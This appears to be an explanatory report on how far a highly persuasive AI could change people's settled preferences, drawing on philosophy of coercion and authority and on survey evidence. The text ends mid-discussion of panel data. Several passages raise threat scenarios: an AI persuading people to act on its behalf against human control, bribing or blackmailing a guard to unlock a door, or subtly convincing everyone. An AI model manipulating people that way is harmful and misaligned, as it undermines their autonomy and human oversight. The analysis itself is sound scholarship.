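# Can a superhumanly persuasive AI change a person's settled preferences, and where do the limits of persuasion lie?

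## What the question asks

Persuasion means getting someone to believe, want or do something through communication they remain free to reject, without changing their options or incentives. Parents, preachers, advertisers and election canvassers all do it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT can now do it too, sometimes because a user or company has told them to argue for something and sometimes as a by-product of giving advice.

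People who build and study AI systems disagree about how persuasive AI could become. Some expect an advanced AI to talk almost anyone into almost anything. Others think that words alone have never had that kind of power, and that influence over people comes mostly from office, money, reputation and personal ties. Tadepalli (2026) warns in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if the first group is right, AI would endanger both democratic institutions, including elections, and human control over AI itself, since a system that cannot yet act in the world might convince people to act on its behalf.

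### What Altman, Musk and Caplan claimed

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, popularized the idea of superhumanly persuasive AI on 25 October 2023. He wrote on X that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". In this report, superhuman persuasion means persuading clearly better than the best human persuaders. Altman was predicting that AI might surpass them while people were still better than AI at much else.

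Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, went further on 19 October 2026. He wrote that many people were "going to get one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences" and that he might be one of them. The verb comes from gaming, where it means defeating an opponent with a single attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026). Musk named no existing system that could do this and described no case of it. He also didn't say what being one-shotted would involve, and his sentence fits each of the very different possibilities that IBTimes UK lists. A person might accept a misleading argument on the spot, make an important decision they would otherwise have refused, or merely have an unusually convincing conversation, in which case Musk was exaggerating somewhat.

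The best-known denial comes from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Bryan Caplan on why you should stop reading the news* (2023), published three weeks after Altman's post. The host, Rob Wiblin, had just agreed with him that intelligence makes only so much prediction and manipulation possible, while adding that nobody knows exactly where the limits lie. Caplan replied that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", and added, "Words don't work that way." Wiblin agreed with that too.

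Caplan's denial covers only the claim that a short string of words could make a particular person do something that person is determined not to do. He does believe that words can change lives and even start wars. Earlier in the same 80,000 Hours interview, he estimated that his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* had persuaded some hundreds of people to have children, and said he would not be surprised if more than a thousand people existed because of it. His evidence was polls of his own Twitter followers, so the estimate is rough. He also thought it very hard for a psychologically normal person to follow a biased news source for a long time without picking up its outlook, even when the person knows about the bias. And he called it almost certain that the printing press had caused the European wars of religion.

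Altman's worry has changed too. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an October 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he thought a lot about AI models taking over the world by accident. He said that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. Cowen answered that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade", and that he worried about this less than many of his friends in AI. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

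### Three questions in one

These statements sound like two sides of a single argument, but they answer different questions.

Altman's 2023 post is about whether an AI persuades better than people do. It could do so even if neither changes anyone's views very much. Suppose the best human canvasser shifts listeners by 4 points on a 100-point scale and a chatbot shifts them by 6. The chatbot is 50% more effective than the best human, which makes it superhuman, but its listeners still hold roughly the views they held before.

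How far any persuader, human or machine, could move a given person is a separate question. Caplan's ten words are a claim about that limit, and so is Musk's prediction, at least on its more dramatic readings. The limit is hard to test. Even a thousand failed attempts can't rule out that a cleverer speaker would have succeeded, and one person who gives way completely shows that such people exist but not how common they are.

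The question also concerns what changes in the person. Persuasion might change someone's answer to a survey, only for them to return to the old answer a month later. Or it might change a settled preference, roughly one that is stable over time, held with confidence and acted on even when that requires a sacrifice. Caplan's example is the wish to stay alive, which for most people is about as settled as a preference gets. Altman's post does not address whether AI could change settled preferences, since an AI could become the best persuader in the world by shifting only loosely held opinions.

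Altman's and Caplan's 2023 claims could therefore both be right. An AI might be more persuasive than any living human and still be unable to persuade Caplan in ten words. Musk's claim is harder to reconcile with Caplan's, but whether they conflict depends on what Musk meant by "one-shotted."

### Belief, attitude, preference, intention and behaviour

To say what a persuader has changed, it helps to distinguish five terms that people tend to blur in everyday speech. A belief is what a person takes to be true. An attitude is how favourably the person rates something, which persuasion researchers usually measure on a scale from 0 to 100. A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another that shows in the person's choices. An intention is a plan to do something, and behaviour is what the person actually does.

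Suppose a woman called Ruth drives to work and thinks the train on the new railway line takes an hour. A colleague shows her a timetable, and she now believes it takes forty minutes. Her attitude has changed too. Last month she would have rated commuting by train at 40 out of 100, and now she rates it at 65. But she still rates driving at 80, so her preference has not changed, and she takes the car when offered both at the same price.

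She may still form an intention. The colleague is keen, and Ruth sincerely says that she will try the train on Monday, but on Monday it rains and she drives. Some weeks later her car spends five days at the garage, and she takes the train every morning. She goes back to driving as soon as the car is ready, so her behaviour changed sharply without her coming to prefer the train. If her employer had told her to travel by train and she had obeyed while still wishing to drive, that would be compliance, which means doing what is asked without coming to want it for its own sake.

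The gap between behaviour and preference also affects how to read Caplan's story about his book. Having a child is a huge decision, but Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant at the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, said it had been a fairly close call for him. He said he had already been inclined to agree with some of the book, and that there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance it had tipped his decision. A small push can change the choice of someone who is nearly indifferent. The size of an act is therefore a poor guide to how far the persuader moved someone, and how firmly they leaned the other way beforehand matters more.

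### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the direct evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments that share a basic design. Here is a typical one, with invented numbers.

Researchers recruit 1,000 adults and ask each to rate a policy, such as free bus travel for pensioners, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). A computer then randomly assigns people to two groups. People in one group each have a ten-minute text conversation with an AI instructed to argue for the policy. People in the other each have a control conversation, which is the same length and with the same AI but about something unrelated, such as houseplants. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again.

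Randomly assigning 500 people to each group should give both groups much the same mix of ages, politics and stubbornness at the start. If people could choose their conversation, those already curious about bus fares might pick the one about bus fares, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of that curiosity.

The control conversation deals with another problem, which is that ratings drift. People answer a little differently the second time because they have thought about it more, because they were careless the first time, or because ten minutes with any chatbot has put them in a different mood. Say the average in the persuaded group goes from 48 to 60, and in the control group from 48 to 50. The persuasive effect is the first change minus the second:

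(60 − 48) − (50 − 48) = 10 points.

The subtraction does not remove every source of bias, because people who have just heard ten minutes of argument for free buses can guess what the researchers are looking for and may answer to please them. People who have been discussing houseplants have no such cue. To compare the AI's persuasive effect with a human's, researchers add a third group that talks to a human persuader.

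Chance also affects an estimate like this. If individual changes in rating typically vary by about 20 points around their average, then with 500 people in each group, chance will rarely shift the result by more than 2.5 points either way. With 50 in each group, the margin is about 8 points, so an effect of 10 points would be much less certain.

Researchers report effects in several units. A change of 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale is a change in an average rating. Percentage points, strictly speaking, describe a change in a share. If 40% of people plan to vote for a candidate before a conversation and 44% do afterwards, the share has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10% of its original size. Writers often call both kinds of change "points" or "percentage points", but a 10-point rise in the average rating does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

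The other common unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If ratings of free bus travel have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point effect is 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person in the persuaded group is then more favourable than about 66% of the control group. Researchers can use this unit to compare a study that used a 100-point scale with one that used a 7-point scale. But among people who already mostly agree, the standard deviation might be only 12.5 points, and the same 10-point shift becomes 0.8 standard deviations even though nobody has moved any further.

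All of this evidence is about attitudes. To measure a preference, researchers have to let people choose between things they can actually have. To find out whether the preference was settled, they also have to offer the choice again later, or make people give something up to act on it.

An average also doesn't show which listeners moved. For each group of ten, the table below shows how many end up in favour, that is, above 50.

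| What happens to the ten listeners | Average shift | In favour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All ten go from 35 to 45 | 10 points | 0 |
| All ten go from 45 to 55 | 10 points | 10 |
| Two go from 35 to 85, eight stay at 35 | 10 points | 2 |
| Seven go from 35 to 55, two fall from 35 to 15, one stays at 35 | 10 points | 7 |

An average shift of 10 points among ten listeners can describe very different outcomes. If all ten move from 35 to 45, each has softened a little but none has changed sides. If all ten move from 45 to 55, they all change sides. If two move from 35 to 85 and the other eight don't move, those two have gone through something like what Musk seems to have had in mind. Altman's later worry, about a model that subtly convinces everyone, looks more like the cases in which all ten shift slightly.

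Each person is in only one group, so a persuaded listener's two ratings can't show how that listener would have answered after the control conversation about houseplants. Researchers can instead compare the spread of changes in the two groups. If 3 in every 100 people jump by 40 points or more after the control conversation, and 9 in every 100 do so after the persuasive one, then persuasion probably caused about 6 large jumps per 100 listeners.

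## How persuasion differs from force, authority and incentive

Ruth might take the train because her colleague convinced her or because her employer told her to. Persuasion, force, authority and incentives can all produce the same act, but they change different parts of the decision behind it.

### A model of a decision

Decision theory supplies a simple way to take a decision apart. Each option open to a person may lead to several outcomes. The person thinks each outcome has some probability (p) and wants it to some degree (w). The value of the option is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times want:

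value = p₁ × w₁ + p₂ × w₂ + …

The person picks the option with the highest value. Nobody has such exact numbers in mind, and some people would refuse on principle to put a number on certain things. The formula is still useful because it separates options, probabilities and wants from one another.

Suppose a farmer called Marta owns the land her grandfather bought. If she keeps the farm, she thinks there is a 70% chance that it will survive and pass to her daughter, and a 30% chance that it will fail and leave her in debt. On her own scale of how much she wants each outcome, she rates the first at 100 and the second at 10. If she sells now, she is certain to have a comfortable house in town, which she rates at 50.

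Keeping: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. Selling: 50.

So she refuses to sell, and five people come to change that.

An official brings a court order that transfers Marta's land to the county for a reservoir, at the market price. This is force. Her wants and beliefs don't change, but she can no longer keep the farm.

A man threatens to burn down her barns unless she sells. Losing the barns would reduce the value of either outcome of keeping by 40, so keeping is worth only 33 if she is sure he means it. If she thinks he means it with probability q, keeping is worth 73 − 40q, and she sells once q passes 0.575. At q = 0.5, keeping would still be worth 53 and she would not sell.

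A developer offers her three times the market price for the farm. At that price, selling is worth 80 to her, so she accepts, though she values the farm as much as before.

The president of the farmers' cooperative directs her to sell. Her family has followed the cooperative's rulings on land and water for three generations, and she obeys him instead of comparing 73 with 50 herself.

Finally, a neighbour who is a retired hydrologist goes through thirty years of well records with her. She learns that the water table is falling faster than she had realised, and lowers her estimate of the farm's chance of survival from 70% to 40%. The neighbour has changed only this estimate, but keeping the farm is now worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46, so she decides to sell.

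The neighbour might have persuaded her without any new facts, by directing her attention. Suppose Marta has always known that her daughter might come home to the farm only out of duty, but has never taken this into account until a question from the neighbour brings it to mind. She now splits the 70% chance of an heir into a 35% chance of a willing one, which she still values at 100, and a 35% chance of an unwilling one, which she values at only 30. Keeping the farm is then worth 35 + 10.5 + 3 = 48.5, just less than selling.

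So far, nobody has changed how much Marta wants any particular outcome. A friend might do that over a winter of long conversations that leave her caring less whether the land stays in the family. If the value she places on the farm's survival falls from 100 to 60, keeping the farm is worth 45 to her, even though her beliefs haven't changed since the autumn.

The neighbour changed what Marta expected and the friend changed what she wanted, though in everyday speech we would say that both had brought her to prefer selling. Anyone claiming that an AI has changed a settled preference therefore has to check that it did not only correct or distort the person's estimate of how things would turn out.

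### What she wants once they have gone

A simple test separates most of these cases. Remove the influencer, along with whatever they brought, and ask what Marta still wants.

| Who comes | What changes in the decision | What she wants once they have gone |
|---|---|---|
| The official with a court order | Keeping is no longer possible | To keep the farm |
| The man who threatens her barns | Keeping is worth 33 instead of 73 | To keep the farm |
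| The developer with a high bid | Selling is worth 80 instead of 50 | To keep the farm |
| The cooperative's president | His directive replaces her comparison | To keep the farm, once she does her own weighing |
| The neighbour with well records | The chance of survival is 40% instead of 70% | To sell |
| The friend who talks with her all winter | She wants the farm's survival at 60 instead of 100 | To sell |

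The test is less precise than it looks in the table. If the county forces Marta to move into town, she may come to like it there. A payment or a threat can also have effects that outlast it, on which there is separate evidence. Persuasion, too, can wear off. Marta may forget the well records by spring and gradually return to her old view.

A successful lie also passes the removal test. If the neighbour forged the records, Marta will still want to sell long after he has left the district. To tell persuasion from manipulation, we also have to ask whether she would still want to sell after learning exactly how he had changed her mind.

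### Authority as a replacement for judgement

The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1961), in *Between Past and Future*, defined authority by contrasting it with force and persuasion. People often mistake authority for power or violence because it demands obedience, but in her view a ruler who has to use force has already lost authority. She argued that persuasion presupposes equality between speaker and listener, so a ruler who starts arguing has set authority aside for the time being. Under authority, people obey because they and the person commanding them both accept a hierarchy in which each has a place.

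Arendt traced part of this idea to Plato, who decided after the death of Socrates that persuasion was not enough to guide people and looked for a way to compel them without violence. He took his models from unequal relationships, such as physician and patient or helmsman and passengers. The patient comes under the physician's authority by falling ill, before the physician gives any instruction. Because the patient trusts the physician's knowledge, the physician doesn't need threats or arguments.

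She also thought that authority in this sense had vanished from the modern world, along with the religion and tradition that once supported it. The blog essay *What Was Authority?* quotes the historian Theodor Mommsen, who described the Roman original as "more than advice and less than a command". That describes the cooperative's president rather well, so perhaps this kind of authority survives in small places. Her sharp distinction between authority and argument is harder to maintain in practice. The president might explain his reasons at length, and Marta might find them quite good but still obey mainly because he is the president.

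In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how it could ever be justified to subject one's will to someone else's. Himma (2006), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me*, sets out the three claims on which Raz's answer rests. First, an authority's directive replaces the subject's own judgement about what to do. Second, the directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the subject. Third, the authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have most reason to do by following it than by following their own judgement.

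Marta benefits from the president's better judgement only if it replaces her own. Suppose he is right about land sales nine times in ten and she is right seven times in ten. If she treats his directive as advice and overrules him whenever she disagrees, she will still be right only seven times in ten.

The rest of Himma's title makes the obvious objection that knowing better does not give anyone a right to command. But a president with no right to direct Marta can still have authority over her in the psychological sense if she lets his word settle the matter. Benjamin McMyler describes how the philosopher Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's account to beliefs, so that a person may believe what someone says instead of weighing the evidence, just as they may do what someone says instead of weighing the options.

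### Threats and offers

Most recent philosophy about threats starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Going by the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the man with the matches coerces Marta out of her farm if all of the following hold:

- He aims to stop her keeping it.
- He tells her that, if she keeps it, he will bring about something that makes keeping it worse for her than giving it up.
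- She finds this credible.
- She gives up the farm.
- She does so at least partly to make the fire less likely.

The last condition excludes cases where the threat isn't what moves the person. Marta might sell after the man threatens her, but only because she sees how upset he is and feels sorry for him. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on Nozick, uses a similar case to explain the condition. The definition also excludes physical force, since someone who drags Marta off her land gives her nothing to choose between. It also requires success, so if she laughs at the man and stays, he has only attempted coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports disagreement on both points, partly because police and prisons use threats and physical restraint together for the same purpose.

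It makes more sense to class a bluff with threats than with persuasion, although it fits the decision model awkwardly. If the man would never really burn anything, he has changed only Marta's beliefs and none of her outcomes, as a dishonest persuader would. But he has made her believe that he will punish her for refusing, and once he is gone she wants her farm as much as ever.

In both a threat and an offer, the speaker promises to do something if and only if the listener makes a certain choice. "Your money or your life" is robbery when an armed man says it in an alley, but it might be a life-saving offer from a drug company. Nozick told threats and offers apart by comparing the proposal with the normal or expected course of events, usually called the baseline. Marta would be worse off than before the proposal if she turned down the arsonist, but not if she turned down the developer.

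"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and the two differ in Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient would prefer. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion set the standard for later work, asks instead whether the proposal would leave the person worse off than they ought to be, and whether they have any reasonable choice but to give in.

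David Zimmerman argued that some offers coerce too. His example is an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island after making sure that nobody there can build a boat. Marta's case would be similar if the developer had bought the only road to market and closed it before making his bid. Zimmerman would compare the bid with the position she would be in if the developer had left the road open.

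These disputes matter much more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether anyone was persuaded. Whether the developer threatened Marta or made her an offer, he changed the outcomes of her options but not her beliefs about farming.

### Other lists

*The Bases of Social Power* (1959), by the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven, divides influence differently, into five sources: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise and referent power, which comes from people's wish to be like someone. Raven later added information, meaning the content of a message regardless of who delivers it. Information comes closest to persuasion by argument, and legitimacy and expertise both belong under authority. French and Raven also thought that changes produced by reward and coercion stay dependent on the person holding the power, which is close to what the removal test measures.

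The political economist Charles Lindblom used a shorter list in *Politics and Markets* (1977): authority, exchange and persuasion. The economist Kenneth Boulding listed threat, exchange and love in *Three Faces of Power* (1989), and his "love" included respect and loyalty as well as affection.

The decision model does not fully account for love and referent power. If Marta sells her farm because a woman she has admired since childhood sold hers, she may be copying without thinking, which resembles authority. She may also have taken the woman's choice as evidence about farming, or want to be like her. An observer would find it hard to tell which.

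### Warnings, experts, bribes and selected facts

An employer tells his workers that the plant will close if they vote for a union. If he would rather stay open and commits himself to closing only to scare them, he is threatening them. If he would close anyway and is just letting them know, he is warning them. The handout on Nozick marks an intermediate case as disputed, in which the employer truthfully says he would close, but says it because he hopes to deter them. Nozick's criterion is whether the employer decided on the closure partly to make voting for the union less attractive. By that standard the intermediate case is a warning, and the decision model gives the same answer. A vote for the union would have led to closure even if the employer had said nothing, so he changed only what the workers knew. But the workers hear the same sentence in all three cases, and an employer who is making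 a threat has every reason to call it a warning.

Expert testimony lies between persuasion and authority. In *Sophistry on Steroids*, Robin McKenna describes someone who defers so much to a political commentator that they adopt the commentator's view on taxes just from learning what it is. McKenna calls this influence but not persuasion, and would call it persuasion only if the person had changed their mind after reading something the commentator wrote. Suppose the retired hydrologist had left his records at home and told Marta only that her well would be dry in ten years. She would be deferring to authority if she believed him because hydrologists know about wells. But if she considered how often he had been right before and what he stood to gain, she would be weighing his word as evidence, and he would be at least partly persuading her.

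Most real cases mix persuasion with force, authority or incentive. Even with the records on the kitchen table, Marta has to trust that he measured the wells properly. McKenna notes a related worry among philosophers that it may be impossible to separate the force of an argument from the power of the person making it, especially when one side has much more power than the other.

A bribe is an incentive, though people often describe it as persuasion, as when someone says that a developer finally persuaded a landowner with a cheque. The developer did change her beliefs about what she would get by talking to her, but he was telling her about a payment that he himself would make if she agreed. A neighbour who tells her that some third party is paying triple for land in the valley is persuading her, because he is passing on information about the world.

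A speaker can also promise rewards or threaten punishments that don't involve money. Marta's daughter might say she will stop visiting unless Marta sells the farm. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person's own good justifies reasoning or pleading with them, but not compelling them. He counted public opinion among the means of compulsion and thought social stigma could be as effective as the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stipulates a narrower sense of coercion that excludes mere disapproval. The daughter's ultimatum, though it is only words, goes beyond disapproval because Marta would lose her daughter's visits by keeping the farm.

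The line between persuasion and manipulation is hardest to draw when someone chooses which true facts to show. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuaders, who give people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulators, who deceive them. Suppose the neighbour shows Marta only the ten driest of his thirty years of records. Every figure is accurate, but she puts the farm's chance of survival at 40% and sells. The full record would have lowered her estimate only to 65%, at which keeping the farm is worth 68.5, and she would have stayed.

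McKenna quotes a definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas that looks stricter. One person rationally persuades another if the persuader gives only reasons, the other person adopts the view because they recognise some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. The neighbour who told Marta about the ten dry years seems to meet every condition, because dry years are a reason to worry about a well and Marta recognised them as one.

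The neighbour did wrong by relying on her false belief that she was seeing a fair sample. A lawyer in court also leaves things out, but everyone in the room knows which side the lawyer is on and can discount the speech accordingly. If the neighbour had said that he wanted the farm sold and that he had picked the years to suit, he would have been an ordinary advocate, though probably a less successful one. Similarly, when someone instructs a chatbot to argue one side, whether its choice of true facts is manipulative depends largely on how the listener believes it chose them.

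### How much the word should cover

People disagree about what counts as superhuman persuasion. Some include blackmail, bribery, deception, hypnosis and drugs, since an AI might use any of them to get its way. Others include only talk. A sceptic and a believer can therefore argue for a long time about different things, with the sceptic picturing an ordinary conversation that ends in total agreement and the believer picturing extortion.

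If persuasion is defined broadly enough to include bribery and blackmail, superhuman persuasion seems very likely. An AI with plenty of money and access to people's private messages could presumably bribe and blackmail on a scale no human could. But much of its success would come from its money. If $500,000 changes Marta's mind, the same offer from an inarticulate human would probably have changed it too.

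A fairer comparison would have the AI and the human each bargain with the same farmer and see which of them gets the land for less. Suppose an AI first convinces Marta that the farm's chance of survival is 60% instead of 70%. The value of keeping the farm falls from 73 to 64, so a bid has to add only 14 to the value of selling, instead of 23. Persuasion and money would both contribute to the sale, and an experimenter could measure the effect of persuasion by how much it lowered the price.

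How broadly persuasion is defined also affects what would count against Bryan Caplan's remark that no ten words could make him kill himself. A credible threat against someone's child fits into ten words, and some parents would give up their lives in response. Such a threat might refute Caplan on the broad definition, but it is irrelevant on the narrow one because it works through what the speaker could do to the child.

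Treating persuasion as whatever gets people to comply repeats a mistake Arendt saw among social scientists. They treated authority as "whatever makes people obey" and so called violence a kind of authority. By that reasoning, she wrote, she could call the heel of her shoe a hammer because she used it to drive nails into the wall.

The broad definition is still useful to someone who fears that an AI will get a guard to unlock a door, since a single act of compliance is enough to do the damage and it hardly matters whether the guard was convinced or bribed. The precautions differ, though, because limits on an AI's access to money and private data would help against bribery and blackmail but much less against a good argument. A bribed guard may also want the door locked as much as ever, so the guard's compliance would be no evidence that an AI can change a settled preference.

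A definition can also be too narrow. McKenna defines persuasion as intentional and thinks it reasonable to doubt that AI systems have intentions. He therefore treats AI as a technology people use to persuade, so that the intentions belong to whoever deploys it. This covers a campaign's chatbot but excludes the accidental persuasion that Sam Altman worries about. There is little reason to exclude it when studying how far AI can influence people, because Marta's estimate of her farm's chances can fall from 70% to 40% whether or not anyone intended it.

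## What makes a preference settled

For years, Marta had preferred to keep her farm. She was sure of this preference and had refused to sell because of it, so it was settled by any ordinary standard. But a retired hydrologist's well records changed her mind in one evening.

### Wants that rest on beliefs

Marta's preference for keeping the farm was a conclusion from her wants and her estimates of the consequences, so a new estimate was enough to overturn it. Her wish for the farm to stay in the family was a basic want, meaning one that a person holds for its own sake. The records didn't change that wish, which stayed at 100, so selling made her sad.

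In 1739, the Scottish philosopher David Hume described preferences that depend on a belief. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he wrote that he might long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases". Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1981), describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. Telling him what is in the bottle ends his desire to drink from it, but not his desire for gin.

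It can be hard to tell whether a want is basic, even for the person who has it. Suppose Marta wants the farm to stay in the family largely because she believes her grandfather hoped it would. In the attic she finds a letter in which he calls the farm a burden and prays that his grandchildren will get out. Within a minute, the value she places on the farm's survival falls from 100 to 60. A winter of talks with her friend would have lowered it to the same level. If the want had been basic, it would have stayed at 100 after she read the letter. A persuader who knew which beliefs a person's wants depended on might therefore change some wants that look fixed, and nobody knows how many of our deepest wants depend on a belief in this way.

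### Whether argument can reach a basic want

Hume thought that reasoning can't change basic wants because, unlike beliefs, they make no claim about the world that evidence could contradict. Thirst and anger, for example, don't represent anything. He argued that a want can be unreasonable only if it rests on something that doesn't exist or if the person picks means that won't achieve it. On his view, someone who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning. He called reason "the slave of the passions", meaning that it can only help people work out how to get what they already want.

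This limit applies to reasoning, but a speaker can do more than reason. Hume pointed out that some desires, such as kindness to children and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. The friend who seemed to argue Marta out of her attachment to the land may really have been appealing to her existing love for her daughter. On Hume's account, to talk someone out of the love of life, as in Bryan Caplan's example, a speaker would need to find or arouse a stronger passion.

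Williams built on Hume but gave deliberation a larger role. In his view, a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what already motivates them, which includes loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires. Deliberation can also add or remove motivations. Someone who pictures in detail what a change they want would be like may stop wanting it, and Williams says that other people's persuasion can prompt this.

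Williams's test case is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story, whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of clear thinking from his own motives would lead him to enlist. According to *Internal and external reasons*, the family therefore cannot truthfully tell him that he has a reason to enlist. With sufficiently moving rhetoric, they might still get him to enlist, and even to believe in the family tradition. Williams denies only that they would have done this by reasoning, and he adds that there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. Wang Huaping (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), replies that conversion is a separate psychological mechanism, after which a person's new beliefs about what they have reason to do can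 motivate them without help from their old desires. Both philosophers accept that people convert, though they disagree about what to call a reason.

Economists have mostly treated tastes as fixed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, describe the traditional view that an adult's tastes, even a taste for arson, are "not capable of being changed by persuasion". They go further and treat tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone, explaining differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes, including hidden ones. On this account, a man who listens to more and more good music has become better at listening rather than acquired a new taste. Each hour now yields more enjoyment, which lowers the hidden price of enjoyment. Past heroin use, by contrast, reduces the euphoria from each dose, and the user may take more while enjoying it less.

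Stigler and Becker's thesis that tastes stay the same is not evidence that nobody can talk an adult into new preferences. They say that the thesis permits no direct proof and that economists should judge it by how useful it is. Almost any change of heart can be redescribed as a change in skill or cost. Suppose an AI tutor spent a year teaching a football fan to hear what is going on in an opera, and he then gave up his season ticket for a seat at the opera house. Stigler and Becker could say that his tastes had not changed, but he would now rank the opera above the football and be paying to act on that ranking.

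*Where do preferences come from* (Dietrich and List, 2010) distinguishes how a person weighs the properties of things, which is fixed, from which properties they have in mind, which varies. For example, someone choosing a cake may care about sweetness but care more about health. With both properties in mind, they prefer a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one. If they think only of sweetness, their preference reverses, though they weigh the two properties as before and have learned nothing new about either cake. An attack of gallstones could similarly leave a lover of rich food thinking only about whether a dish is healthy.

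Dietrich and List disagree with the objection, which an economist might raise, that the person has simply received information. They argue that a perfectly rational learner would have no reason to distrust their own later choices, whereas an alcoholic may stay out of a bar because he knows how wine will look to him once he is inside. In their model, a persuader can change preferences without offering new facts or new values, and the neighbour did this when he asked whether Marta's daughter would come home gladly or out of duty. The model also suggests why the effect might not last. Gallstones keep a person thinking about health for years, but what Marta sees when she opens the kitchen door the next morning may draw her attention away from the conversation.

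The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses changes that go deeper than attention. In the 2014 talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it, and they tell you it is the best thing that ever happened to them. You can't know what it is like until you have done it, and afterwards you may no longer care about the things you care about now. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's definition of this last kind of change, in which an experience alters someone's point of view enough to revise their "core preferences". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives a more ordinary example, falling in love for the first time, whether with a partner, a friend or one's own child.

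On this view, living through something can change what a person basically wants even if hearing about it cannot. But persuaders can talk people into experiences. Caplan's book might persuade someone to have a baby, and having the baby would then change what they basically want. Paul's critics also think that words can convey more of an experience in advance than she allows. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to her work, argues that resemblances to familiar experiences often give people enough partial knowledge to estimate how desirable an unfamiliar one would be. It deals mainly with the problem of not knowing what the experience is like, and largely leaves out the change in core preferences.

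### Preferences made up on the spot

All these accounts assume that there is a preference to begin with. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic cast doubt on this in the early 1970s by offering people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the likelier bet when asked which they would rather play, yet set a higher price on the long shot when asked what they would sell each one for. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same. People seem to pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the size of the prize when pricing. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked affects the preference they construct.

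Inconsistency of this kind can cost money. Suppose Ruth, the commuter, prices the long shot at $9 and the likelier bet at $6, but would rather play the likelier one. Suppose also that she buys and sells at the same prices. A trader sells her the long shot for $9, lets her swap it for the likelier bet, and buys that back for $6. Ruth again has no bet and is $3 poorer, though she was content with every step.

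Some people who expect superhuman persuasion generalise from cases like this. They argue that nobody's preferences are fully coherent, so a mind that could see all the inconsistencies could lead a person to almost any preference through steps that the person would accept. An AI that had read ten years of someone's messages might know which framing to use at each step.

Ruth's ranking of the bets depends on the question, so after a persuader changes it, the next person can change it back by changing the question again. The trader took $3 from her but gave her no new preference that would prevent this. People also seem most likely to improvise when the choice is unfamiliar, like a pair of odd bets, whereas Marta has had to decide whether to stay on her land every bad year since she inherited it. The incoherence argument is strongest when the persuader needs only a momentary answer, such as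 a signature on a deed of sale, which remains after the seller's mood has passed.

### What surveys of the same people show

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey (2020) measured how much people's survey answers change and how often they change back. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that questioned three groups of adults between 2006 and 2014. Each person answered the same questions three times over four years. The study covered 183 items, from abortion and gender roles to churchgoing.

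Kiley and Vaisey compared two pictures of how people answer. In the first, active updating, a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it, and the adjustment carries forward. In the second, settled dispositions, each person has a fixed baseline, and passing influences move individual answers away from it without shifting it. The pictures differ in what they predict about the third interview:

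third answer = constant + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the share of the weight that goes to the second. If people have fixed baselines, the first two answers are equally informative, and φ is 0.5. If they update, the second answer contains everything useful in the first, and φ rises towards 1.

For most items, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of items showed no evidence of updating. When 2,259 people were asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had fixed baselines and had given a stray answer once, about half, or 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 additional people, under 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change.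 This share was also below 1% on most other items and did not exceed 5% on any.

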